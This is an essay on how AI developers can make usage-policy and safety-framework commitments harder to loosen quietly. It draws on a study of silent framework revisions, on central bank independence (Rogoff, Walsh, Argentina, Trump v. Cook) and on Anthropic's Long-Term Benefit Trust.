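All this depends on people reacting to the announcement. If the researchers keep accepting lower pay until the ban ends, the company's loss also moves back three years and the delay deters nothing, though it still gives the researchers three years to find another job.

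A company could get round the delay by announcing on a quiet day that it may allow military work from 2029. From then on, it could accept any offer at once. To prevent this, the announcement should contain the exact new wording and should lapse if the company doesn't adopt that wording on the stated date.

### A harder procedure for loosening

A company that catches customers using its model to write control software for weapons should be able to forbid that use the same day. Loosening a policy is rarely as urgent, and an escape clause can cover real emergencies. The company might therefore let one executive approve a stricter rule, but require its leadership to approve a looser one in two votes, six months apart. The offer that prompted the first vote may have lapsed by the second.

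The drawback is that a company may hesitate to tighten a rule if it can't easily undo a mistake. Anthropic's old ban on all lobbying content, which also blocked policy research, suggests that such mistakes happen. One solution is to make each tightening provisional for a year, so that the company can withdraw it by the easy procedure before many people have made plans that depend on it.

Someone also has to decide which changes count as loosening, because a company can describe a loosening as a clarification or bundle it with several tightenings. In *Silent Revision*, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute counts a commitment as weakened if it becomes tighter in one respect and looser in another. A company could adopt the same rule and vote on each loosened commitment separately.

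### Customers who bought under the old rules

If a rule limits what the customer itself may do, the company can let existing customers keep the old version until their contracts end. The contract then has to identify that version. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, incorporate the usage policy by reference, so a school agrees to follow a separate document that Anthropic writes. Adding the policy's date to such a clause would show which version the school had accepted.

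Letting existing customers keep the old terms doesn't work for a ban on what other people may do. A hospital that chose a supplier for refusing surveillance work can't keep that ban for itself once the supplier starts selling to a surveillance agency. The supplier can only let the hospital end its contract, with a refund of anything paid in advance and enough time to rebuild its product elsewhere.

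### Reasons, lists and redlines

A written reason gives people something to check later only if it is specific. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how to improve its safety framework, and in 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. Microsoft's stated reason in its changelog was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader can't tell from this that the discussions may now be half as frequent.

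Meta was more direct in its own 2026 changelog, telling readers that the measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu would make such entries compulsory by extending the laws that already require companies to explain changes to their safety frameworks. Companies would have to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text.

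A list of changes is much less useful when the old text is no longer available. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its Responsible Scaling Policy, has a changelog covering four versions. When Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier versions were no longer on the site that had hosted them, so readers had no way to confirm the changes Anthropic listed.

A redline shows every edit, including any the company didn't think worth listing, but not which edits matter or whether they loosen a rule. It helps little with a complete rewrite, where almost all the text is new. Anyone with both versions can make a redline with a word processor's compare function.

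Outsiders can't compare a policy with its earlier version if the company overwrites the old file and nobody has kept a copy. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the edits were trivial, but by late March 2025 Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a text that no longer covered models that matched the most advanced ones without surpassing them.

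### Measuring what companies leave out

*Silent Revision* is the first study to measure how much of a revision a reader can learn from the company's own account of it. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had released more than one labelled version, which gave twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Four pairs came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver.

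Zhu traced 710 commitments, defined as any statements in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. Zhu classified each commitment in an older version as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated to another document, and counted any commitment without a predecessor as added.

A change is material if it alters the scope of the commitment, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material because it weakens the obligation. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is also material, because the company had promised to cover that item, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" is not, because the rule stays the same without the illustration.

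The next step is to ask what someone would learn from the company's changelog, announcement or other account alone. A change is announced if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account identifies the commitment or its general type, but not the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent. The two rates are

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / material changes

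lenient rate = silent / material changes

xAI published no account of any of its revisions, so the rates cover the other eight pairs. These contain 392 material changes, of which companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and left 118 silent. The strict rate is therefore 64% and the lenient rate 30%.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Words in the company's account |
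|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 4,710 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 14,274 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 1,971 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 863 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 358 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 1,353 |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 291 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 2,139 |

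The rates exclude xAI because it explains nothing. This exclusion makes the industry look better than it is. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Long explanations did not help much. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, yet left a larger share of changes unclear than Google DeepMind's 358-word list did. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, but eight pairs are too few to be sure.

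The strict rate is more dependable than the lenient one. A Claude model first coded the entries, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 individually. Three further runs by the same model differed from at least one existing code in 249 entries, so Zhu re-examined those, had fresh copies of the model code them blind, and settled the remaining differences. These checks lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%.

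Two other Claude models also coded a sample of fifty entries. Their agreement with Zhu's codes on whether a change was material was 0.94 and 1.00, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On how well the company had announced the change, agreement was only about 0.6. No human other than Zhu coded anything, and Zhu also designed the rules. Every model involved came from Anthropic, whose documents are part of the sample. Zhu has published the data and instructions, so others can repeat the coding.

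### Weakened commitments

Across all twelve pairs, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and 230 of those changes (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share falls to 48% if the 173 new commitments are included. But a new promise about reporting does not replace a lost promise about testing for someone who relied on the testing promise.

On the strict reading, companies made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the two rates were close, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about the weakenings.

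Much of the difference comes from Google DeepMind, which clearly announced none of its 23 weakenings. Without the company's two revisions, the strict figures are 65% and 59%. Even so, the pattern may well be real, since it appears in seven of the eight pairs.

A company may leave a weakened commitment out of its changelog without meaning to hide it. Changelog writers describe what they set out to do, and may not notice every commitment that changed. Such oversights alone wouldn't make weakenings harder to see than strengthenings, but the writers may also be keener to mention what they have added. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives.

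The wording of individual changes is often more informative than the totals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. It also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. Zhu drew several examples from its comparisons of xAI and Google DeepMind.

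One of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds concerned AI that speeds up AI research. It applied when progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 rate. In version 3.0 of its policy, the company replaced the number and dates with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. It also replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model added relative to competitors' models.

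xAI weakened a commitment to have outside testers try to break its safeguards, and gave no explanation. There may have been good reasons for some of these changes. But as Stelling and colleagues point out, without a changelog and a justification outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a lower standard.

### A large revision and a small one

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows how the two rates are calculated. The old version contained 69 commitments. Anthropic kept nine of them unchanged, strengthened four, and weakened, removed or relocated 56. It also added 26, for a total of 86 material changes. It announced 28 of these changes, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate counts partially announced changes as unannounced, which gives 58/86, or 67%. The lenient rate counts only the 27 that were not announced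 at all, which gives 27/86, or 31%.

Anthropic announced the largest change, ending its promise to pause, and explained at length why it no longer wanted to make such promises alone. Other changes are harder to find. The old policy required a full assessment when a model had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in computing power. Anthropic announced that it would publish regular risk reports but did not say that it had dropped this trigger, so Zhu counts the change as partially announced.

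Anthropic's silent changes included removing a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The company also moved its security audit commitments to the compliance framework without saying in the announcement where they had gone.

The rate weights every change equally, so removing the list counts as much as removing the pause. A company that clearly announces its most important change can still have a high rate. But someone who relied on a particular commitment needs to know what happened to that commitment.

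Five weeks later Anthropic published version 3.1 with a redline. Zhu traced this pair of versions separately and found 61 commitments, of which 56 were unchanged, four were weaker and one was new. The redline shows all five changes. A reader relying only on Anthropic's written notes would have missed two of them wholly or in part, a strict miss rate of 40%.

In those notes, Anthropic described two updates that did not "significantly change the substance of the policy" and smaller edits "for style and clarity". But it didn't mention an edit that affected which internal models a risk report has to cover. The redline shows that edit, but not whether it made the rule stricter or looser. Anthropic has also published a redline for each later version, but not for 3.0, its largest revision.

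### Comparing two versions of a usage policy

Zhu's figures describe safety frameworks and don't apply directly to usage policies, but the same method can be used for both. Anthropic links to the previous version from its usage policy page, so a reader can compare the September 2025 and November 2026 texts. The unit being counted has to change slightly, because most sentences in a usage policy restrict the user. Each restriction on use, duty on users or statement about enforcement can count as one rule.

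Rijo's comparison includes the old wording of several rules. These six examples illustrate the different codes, so their mix doesn't show how common each code is in the policy as a whole.

| September 2025 | November 2026 | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to "anyone who can submit inputs" | Applies to "anyone who submits inputs", with examples | Retained |
| Users may not "create or disseminate" conspiratorial narratives about a specific target | Users may not "create, disseminate, or amplify" them | Strengthened |
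| Anthropic may act if it learns of a violation | Anthropic may act if it suspects one | Strengthened |
| Bans personalised vote or campaign targeting | No equivalent | Removed |
| Requires human review and disclosure for automated content published externally | No equivalent among the high-risk uses | Removed |
| No section on high-risk physical actions | Requires human control and independent safety limits | Added |

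The comparison needs a second reader because some rules are harder to code. The 2025 policy prohibited impersonating "real entities" to mislead others about the origin of content. The new rule is stricter in that it also covers impersonating individuals and pretending to be human, but it exempts clearly disclosed parody. One reader might code this change as mixed, which counts as weakened under Zhu's rule. Another might code it as stronger, on the grounds that disclosed parody never misled anybody and the exemption therefore changes nothing.

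The last step is to compare each material change with Anthropic's post about the revision. Anthropic writes there that it updated the policy "to add controls" for physical actions, so that change is announced. The heading "Refocusing our elections section" gives the subject of the targeting ban but not the direction of the change. If the post has only that heading, the ban's removal is partially announced; if it also has a sentence saying that the ban is gone, the removal is fully announced. The change to the enforcement rule should be coded as silent only if there is no mention of acting on suspicion anywhere in the post.

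Repeating the exercise for the previous revision would probably reveal gaps, because Anthropic introduced its 2025 post as "a summary of some of the changes".

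## What central banks show about handing decisions to an independent body

Notice periods and redlines can slow a company down, but the company still decides whether to drop a ban. Governments had the same difficulty with interest rates, and many dealt with it by handing the decision to a central bank that ministers could not easily overrule. In the sceptical review *The fallacies of central bank independence*, Forder (2022) describes an "extraordinarily rapid global revolution" that was practically over by the time Britain passed its independence law in 1998. Because so many countries made this change, at different times and in different ways, economists can compare the results.

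### A banker stricter than the public

A government that finds it hard to keep inflation low can appoint somebody who minds inflation more than it does. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, worked out what a country gains and loses by doing this. In a simplified version of the model, society's loss in each period is

½[π² + λ(x − k)²], where x = π − πᵉ + e

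As in Barro and Gordon's model, π is actual inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. Output is x per cent above its normal level, the government wants it to be k per cent above, and λ is the weight on output compared with inflation. The new element is e, a shock such as a jump in the oil price. People can't foresee it when they agree wages, but the policymaker sees it before acting.

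Once wages are fixed, the policymaker raises inflation until the harm from a little more, π, equals the benefit, λ(k − x). Substituting for x gives π = λ(πᵉ + k − e)/(1 + λ). Shocks average out to zero, so people who understand the policymaker's position expect inflation of λk, and the outcome is

π = λk − λe/(1 + λ) and x = e/(1 + λ)

With k = 2 and λ = 1, inflation averages 2%, yet output is no higher on average than it would be with zero inflation. The government can, however, use its freedom to soften shocks. When a shock would cut output by 2%, the government lets inflation rise by one percentage point, and output falls by only 1%.

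Suppose it now appoints a banker with λ = 0.25. Average inflation drops to 0.5%, but the banker offsets only a fifth of each shock instead of half, so the same shock lowers output by 1.6%.

By society's own standard (λ = 1), the country is better off with the strict banker unless the typical shock, measured by its standard deviation, exceeds about 4.6% of output. Rogoff showed that the ideal banker places a large but finite weight on inflation, so a banker who ignored output altogether would be too strict. If the typical shock is 2% of output, the best λ is about 0.31.

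A company could likewise give decisions on military work to people who dislike such work more than its executives do. These people would turn down ordinary contracts, but they might also refuse to help restore a power grid after an attack.

### Changing the banker's incentives

*Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995) proposed a way to avoid this drawback. The government appoints a banker who shares the public's preferences, but reduces the banker's pay as inflation rises. If the banker loses c for every percentage point of inflation, average inflation falls from λk to λk − c. A penalty of c = λk, or 2 in the example, brings it to zero. The banker still offsets half of every shock, because the penalty cancels only the constant pull towards higher inflation. Walsh found that such a contract works even if the central bank has information the government lacks.

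A government can get the same result by setting a lower inflation target, as Lars Svensson showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. In the example, an ordinary banker told to aim for −2% ends up with average inflation of zero. This requires no salary clause, but the government has to announce a target it doesn't expect the bank to hit.

In a survey of reforms, Walsh judged that New Zealand's system came closest to a performance contract. Under a 1989 law, the finance minister and the governor of the central bank publicly agreed on an inflation target, at first 0 to 2%, and the minister could dismiss the governor for poor performance. Inflation went slightly above the ceiling in the mid-1990s, and the governor, Don Brash, kept his job. Keeping him may have been sensible because the miss was small, but it also shows that a penalty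 takes effect only if someone chooses to apply it.

Incentives designed for one problem can also work badly for the next. *Optimal contracts and inflation targets revisited* points out that central banks now have to stop expected inflation from falling too low as well as from rising too high. When interest rates are near zero and can't fall much further, a banker with a personal reason to prefer lower inflation is the wrong person to put in charge.

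### The power to take the decision back

Both designs assume that the government leaves the banker alone. Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the problem. The government that wanted surprise inflation is also the one that has to enforce the contract.

In the example, the government would gain by breaking the contract. Suppose people trust the contract and expect zero inflation. In a year without shocks, the banker delivers that, and society's loss is 2. If the government breaks the contract once wages are fixed, it chooses 1% inflation, output rises to 1% above normal, and the loss falls to 1.

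| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Share of a shock offset | Government's gain from overriding, year without a shock | Same gain when a shock would cut output by 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 2% | One half | None | None |
| Strict banker (λ = 0.25) | 0.5% | One fifth | 0.56 | 1.82 |
| Ordinary banker with a contract | 0% | One half | 1 | 1 |

If the government loses 1.5 by overriding the banker, it won't override a banker under the contract, whatever the shock. It will leave the strict banker alone in quiet years but override him in the slump, when his refusal to help hurts most. This is why Lohmann's banker gives way after large shocks. It's also a reason for a company not to fill a panel with its fiercest critics, since the company will be most tempted to dissolve such a panel in an emergency.

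McCallum also objected that nobody should presume a central bank will give in to temptation merely because nothing binds it. The bank can see that surprises gain nothing on average and stop attempting them. Some central bankers have probably reasoned this way, but outsiders would still need a reason to expect their successors to do the same.

*Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Jensen, 1997) models a government that can revoke its delegation to a central banker. If the government can replace the banker freely and loses nothing by doing so, delegation doesn't solve the credibility problem, because people expect a replacement whenever the government would gain from one. Inflation is lower if replacing the banker imposes a loss on the government, but in a single round no finite loss removes the excess inflation entirely.

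Jensen also found that when a government has a reputation to protect, making delegation hard to reverse makes the ideal policy harder to sustain. The high inflation that follows a broken promise becomes milder, so the government has less reason to keep its promises. Partial independence therefore helps more when few people trust the government than when its reputation already gives it enough reason to keep them.

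### Independence and inflation in the data

In the best-known comparison, published in 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers scored the independence of central banks in 16 rich countries, mostly from the banks' legal position, and compared the scores with economic results from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3% inflation. Spain and New Zealand, whose banks scored near the bottom, averaged 8.5% and 7.6%. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, or to how much either varied.

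Rogoff's model predicts the lower inflation, but it also predicts that a stricter banker should let output swing more. One possible explanation for why output did not swing more is that politicians cause some of the swings by stimulating the economy before elections, and independent banks cause fewer of them.

With only 16 countries and no allowance for other differences between them, the comparison can't show that independence caused the low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have punished any government that let prices rise, whatever the legal status of the central bank. Adam Posen's *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) makes this kind of argument about banks and other lenders, who lose when inflation erodes the value of what borrowers owe them. Where lenders are strong enough to influence politics, they may obtain both an independent central bank and low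 inflation. Posen measured how effectively each country's financial sector could oppose inflation, and once he included this measure, independence explained little.

Posen also tested more directly whether independence makes a central bank credible. If people believe an independent bank's promise to cut inflation, they should accept smaller wage rises at once, and inflation should fall with less unemployment. Posen studied 17 rich countries between 1950 and 1989 and found that cutting inflation took no less unemployment where the central bank was independent.

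Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron widened the sample to 62 countries in 1997 and allowed for several other influences on inflation between 1973 and 1994. Openness to trade, political instability and past inflation mattered, while central bank independence made little difference. But scores based on central bank law may be a poor measure of independence in such a broad sample. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti had found in 1992 that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often governors lost their jobs was a better guide to inflation. Argentina averaged almost one new governor a year between 1950 and 1989.

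Later researchers compared the same countries before and after a reform, which rules out fixed differences between countries as an explanation. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson published such a study in 2008, covering reforms since the 1970s. Reforms lowered inflation most in countries with a middling level of constraint on their leaders, because strongly constrained governments had less of a problem to solve and weakly constrained ones could ignore the new law. Government spending rose in some of the countries where inflation fell, which suggests that politicians found another way to win the same support.

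Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that greater legal independence for central banks was associated with lower inflation, especially in democracies but also elsewhere. Countries often tighten budgets and open up trade at the same time as they reform their central banks, so studies like this one can't fully isolate the law's effect.

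Britain offers clearer evidence of what people believed. In May 1997 the new government announced without warning that the Bank of England would set interest rates. The gap in yields between ordinary British government bonds and those that protect against inflation indicates how much inflation investors expect. Mark Spiegel of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that long-term expectations fell by roughly half a percentage point after the announcement. Investors evidently thought the change would last.

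Judging by these studies, legal independence probably helps keep inflation low where governments already find laws hard to ignore, but a country can't achieve this just by copying another country's statute.

### Argentina's rule without a decision-maker

Kydland and Prescott had argued for rules, and a simple enough rule needs no independent expert to apply it. Argentina adopted such a rule in April 1991, after inflation of more than 2,000% in 1990. The Convertibility Law fixed the currency to the US dollar, at one peso to the dollar from 1992, and required the central bank to hold reserves to back the money it issued. Under this arrangement, called a currency board, the bank could no longer print money to pay the government's bills.

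By 1994 Argentina's inflation was about 4%. In 1995 a financial crisis spread from Mexico, depositors pulled money out of Argentine banks and unemployment rose above 18%, yet the government kept the peso pegged to the dollar. Because it refused to devalue even then, many people became convinced that it never would. More than half of bank deposits and loans were soon in dollars, although most borrowers earned pesos.

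Argentines' reliance on the peso's fixed rate to the dollar strengthened the government's promise to keep it, because a devaluation would bankrupt borrowers who owed dollars. It also made the failure worse when the promise broke. A recession began in 1998, Brazil devalued its currency in January 1999, and the strong dollar made Argentine goods expensive abroad. The government could neither devalue nor create money, and its spending cuts deepened the slump. In April 2001 the president removed the head of the central bank, who had opposed the economy minister's plans to loosen the rules.

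In December 2001, as depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, Argentina's government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Dozens of people died in the unrest that followed, the president resigned, and the country defaulted on more than $80 billion of debt. Congress ended the peso's peg to the dollar in January 2002. The economy shrank by about 11% that year, and the peso fell to nearly four to the dollar. The government converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.40 to the dollar, so at a market rate of 3.50, a saver had 40 cents left of each dollar.

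Argentina's currency board was a real commitment that ended hyperinflation and held for more than ten years. But the law contained no procedure for leaving it gradually, so Argentina applied it in full until abandoning it altogether. A company that bans a use absolutely and encourages others to rely on the ban takes a similar risk on a smaller scale.

### The attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor

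The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has unusually strong legal protection, and President Donald Trump has tested that protection since 2025. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, Congress doesn't control its budget, and the president can remove a governor only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to fire one governor, Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038, over allegations that she made false statements on mortgage applications before joining the Fed. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111-year history.

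Cook denies the allegations and calls them a pretext. Trump wants much lower interest rates, and replacing Cook could give his appointees a majority on the board (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). If Cook is right, this is the case McCallum described, in which a government that dislikes its delegate's decisions acts against the delegate.

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine Supreme Court justices allowed Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook to stay in office while her lawsuit continues. They rejected the argument that only the president can judge what counts as cause for dismissal. They also held that a governor is entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, which Cook had not received. The court recognised that the threat of dismissal can influence governors even if nobody is dismissed, because governors who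 could lose their jobs over any past misstep would know that when they voted on interest rates.

The justices did not decide whether the allegations amount to cause, and a footnote says that nothing forbids Trump from "trying again" with proper notice. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that he set up a committee in October to investigate Cook. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), its members are Trump's chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and his appointee as head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The committee will recommend whether there is cause to fire her.

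The White House first wanted a hearing in early November, then scheduled it for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). On 17 November Cook's lawyer released a letter refusing to take part and calling the panel a façade for a decision already made. The administration has said the panel may hold her absence against her. If Trump fires her again, the courts will probably have to decide what "cause" means.

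So far the law has made removing a governor slow and public. Trump has spent more than a year trying to remove one, and the Fed did not cut its key interest rate in the first half of 2026. The law hasn't prevented other kinds of pressure. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, and ended it in April, shortly before his term as chairman ran out.

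Other US agencies have less protection. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided the same day, the Supreme Court held that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, despite a law requiring a reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only current exception to the general rule that presidents can remove such officials. The majority based that exception on the long history of independent national banks, so a new regulator could not rely on it. Congress could also remove the Fed's protection by amending the law.

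### Electricity regulators and carbon prices

Governments delegate other decisions for the same reason. A minister who promised a fair price to the builder of a power line, for example, may later want to please voters with cheaper bills. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that a minister who lacks credibility needs something closer to a trustee, who holds the power for others' benefit and doesn't share the minister's interest in the next election. The usual delegate is an agent with the same aims as the minister, chosen because the minister lacks time or expertise.

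If Majone is right, regulators should be most independent where investors most need reassurance. Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2005 by comparing regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors. He scored how their heads are appointed and dismissed, who controls their money and staff, and whether ministers can overturn their decisions. Utility regulators tended to have more formal independence than those in areas such as food safety. Regulators also had less independence in countries where many parties or institutions could block a policy change, presumably because promises there were already harder to reverse. The scores measure legal design, so they can't show whether investors believed the promises.

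Carbon policy requires promises that last much longer. A steel company will replace a furnace only if it expects carbon emissions to be expensive for decades. *Credible Commitment in Carbon Policy* (2012), by Steffen Brunner, Christian Flachsland and Robert Marschinski, examines ways to make such promises believable. Besides delegation, it considers legislation and giving private owners lasting rights in emission permits, so that they would lose money if a government weakened the policy.

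Few governments have let an independent body set the carbon price itself, because the price openly shifts costs between households, regions and industries. Britain's Climate Change Committee recommends limits on emissions for five-year periods, but Parliament approves them. A government that sets a different limit has to publish its reasons, which is a much weaker restraint than losing control of the decision.

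In Australia, the legal form of delegation affected which climate bodies survived a change of government. Ministers had created the Climate Commission, which informed the public about climate science, without passing a law. A new government abolished it in September 2013, within two days of taking office. The government also tried to abolish the Climate Change Authority and a public green investment bank, but both had their own statutes and the Senate refused to repeal them. The carbon price, the policy that mattered most to investors, was also a statute, but Parliament repealed it in July 2014, and the surviving bodies had no power to prevent this.

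### What made delegation last

The delegations that lasted tended to combine secure terms of office, an independent budget, a narrow goal that outsiders can measure, published decisions, and supporters outside government. No study has cleanly separated the effects of these features, but individual cases suggest how each makes it harder for a government to take back the power it delegated.

Fixed terms protect officials only if a leader can't easily shorten them. Turkey made its central bank independent by law in 2001, but a decree in 2018 removed the governor's fixed five-year term. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had pressed for lower interest rates, then dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Annual inflation reached 85% in October 2022, partly because of energy prices, but the bank had also been cutting rates while inflation rose. Christina and David Romer propose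 in *Institutions for Monetary Stability* that politicians choose only a board of trustees, who would then choose the policymakers. A leader who wanted a different interest rate would first have to replace the trustees.

Even if a government isn't allowed to abolish an independent body, it can stop the body's work by cutting off its funding. The Fed pays its costs out of its own income, mostly interest on bonds, so Congress can't punish an unpopular decision this way. Australia's former climate commissioners, by contrast, could continue their work only by asking the public for donations.

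A narrow goal lets outsiders tell whether an independent body has failed or has only displeased someone powerful. The Bank of England aims for 2% inflation, and its governor must write an open letter to the finance minister if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. The bank also publishes how each member of its committee voted, so a member's sudden change of position under pressure would at least be visible to outsiders. Few usage rules have a numerical target like the bank's inflation goal.

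Independence can also protect a body from reasonable criticism. Cargill (2016) complains in *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* that the Fed invokes its independence whenever somebody proposes a redesign it doesn't like. This defence is harder to use when a body publishes its reasons and votes, because critics can then criticise particular decisions without demanding control of the next one.

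Outside supporters are the hardest feature to create through written rules, and Posen's work suggests that they may be the most important. Alexander Hamilton wanted private directors to run the first Bank of the United States so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". Congress gave its successor, the Second Bank, similar independence in 1816, but only for a limited period. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill to extend its charter. He won re-election that autumn, and the country did not create another central bank until 1913.

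## Trusts, boards and panels that can refuse a company's change of policy

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given some control of the company to a body whose job is to protect the company's mission. Whether such a body could also protect a usage ban depends on who appoints, removes and pays its members, what information they see, whether they can block a policy change or only advise on it, and who can abolish the body.

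### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five independent trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company. The existing trustees choose new ones, though Anthropic says they consult the company first.

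The Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined Anthropic's Trust in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The other trustees then were Neil Shah, a global health expert who chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair. The fifth seat was empty. Before Stubbs joined, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston observed that the group seemed better equipped to judge foreign policy and economic disruption than the danger of losing control of AI. Expertise in those first two areas may be more useful for judging a ban on surveillance or weapons work.

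The Trust's main power is over Anthropic's board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November sale of shares to the public, the Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four, but gives it no vote on other general matters. The seven co-founders share another special class, which carries 50.1% of the votes on those matters and on the remaining directors, so they can choose the other three.

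The Trust has less control over one of its four seats than over the others. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, says that the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for this "designated" seat. The committee can also stop the Trust from removing the seat's holder if the Trust doesn't allege misconduct. If it does either, Anthropic's employees vote on the matter. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

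The trustees can therefore count on only three of the seven seats. If the founders' three directors and the Trust's other three disagreed about a contract, the holder of the designated seat would decide. Employees might have chosen that person. Some employees joined because of the company's limits on weapons and surveillance, but many own shares that a large contract would make more valuable.

An empty board seat weakens the Trust further. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board. Kingston noted that one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned on 22 May, leaving three directors on each side. The seat was still empty in late October. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum writer loops (2026), found that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before the share sale. For at least five months, the Trust's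 directors could not have outvoted the others, although the trustees could have filled the seat.

### Who can overrule the Trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe". The required supermajority grows over time, on the reasoning that commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful.

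Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that outsiders could not judge the Trust's strength without knowing how many stockholders were needed to override it. Stein-Perlman noted that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so a fairly small group of other investors might have been able to do so. The full terms were still secret on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Anthropic filed its prospectus four days later.

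The share sale moved power from investors to founders. In any vote that counts the founders' 50.1%, investors can't reach a supermajority without the founders. That protects the Trust from impatient shareholders, but not from the executives it may need to restrain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He also expects the Trust to become the dominant body once enough founders have left. A usage ban is therefore less secure if Anthropic's founders want to drop it than if only a later management would.

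The 2023 terms also let only the company, and groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough, enforce the Trust in court. An engineer or hospital that relied on a usage ban could not sue to enforce it.

### The Trust's say over Anthropic's policies

The Trust has some direct powers over Anthropic's safety framework. Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, let the trustees request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also promised to brief the trustees regularly.

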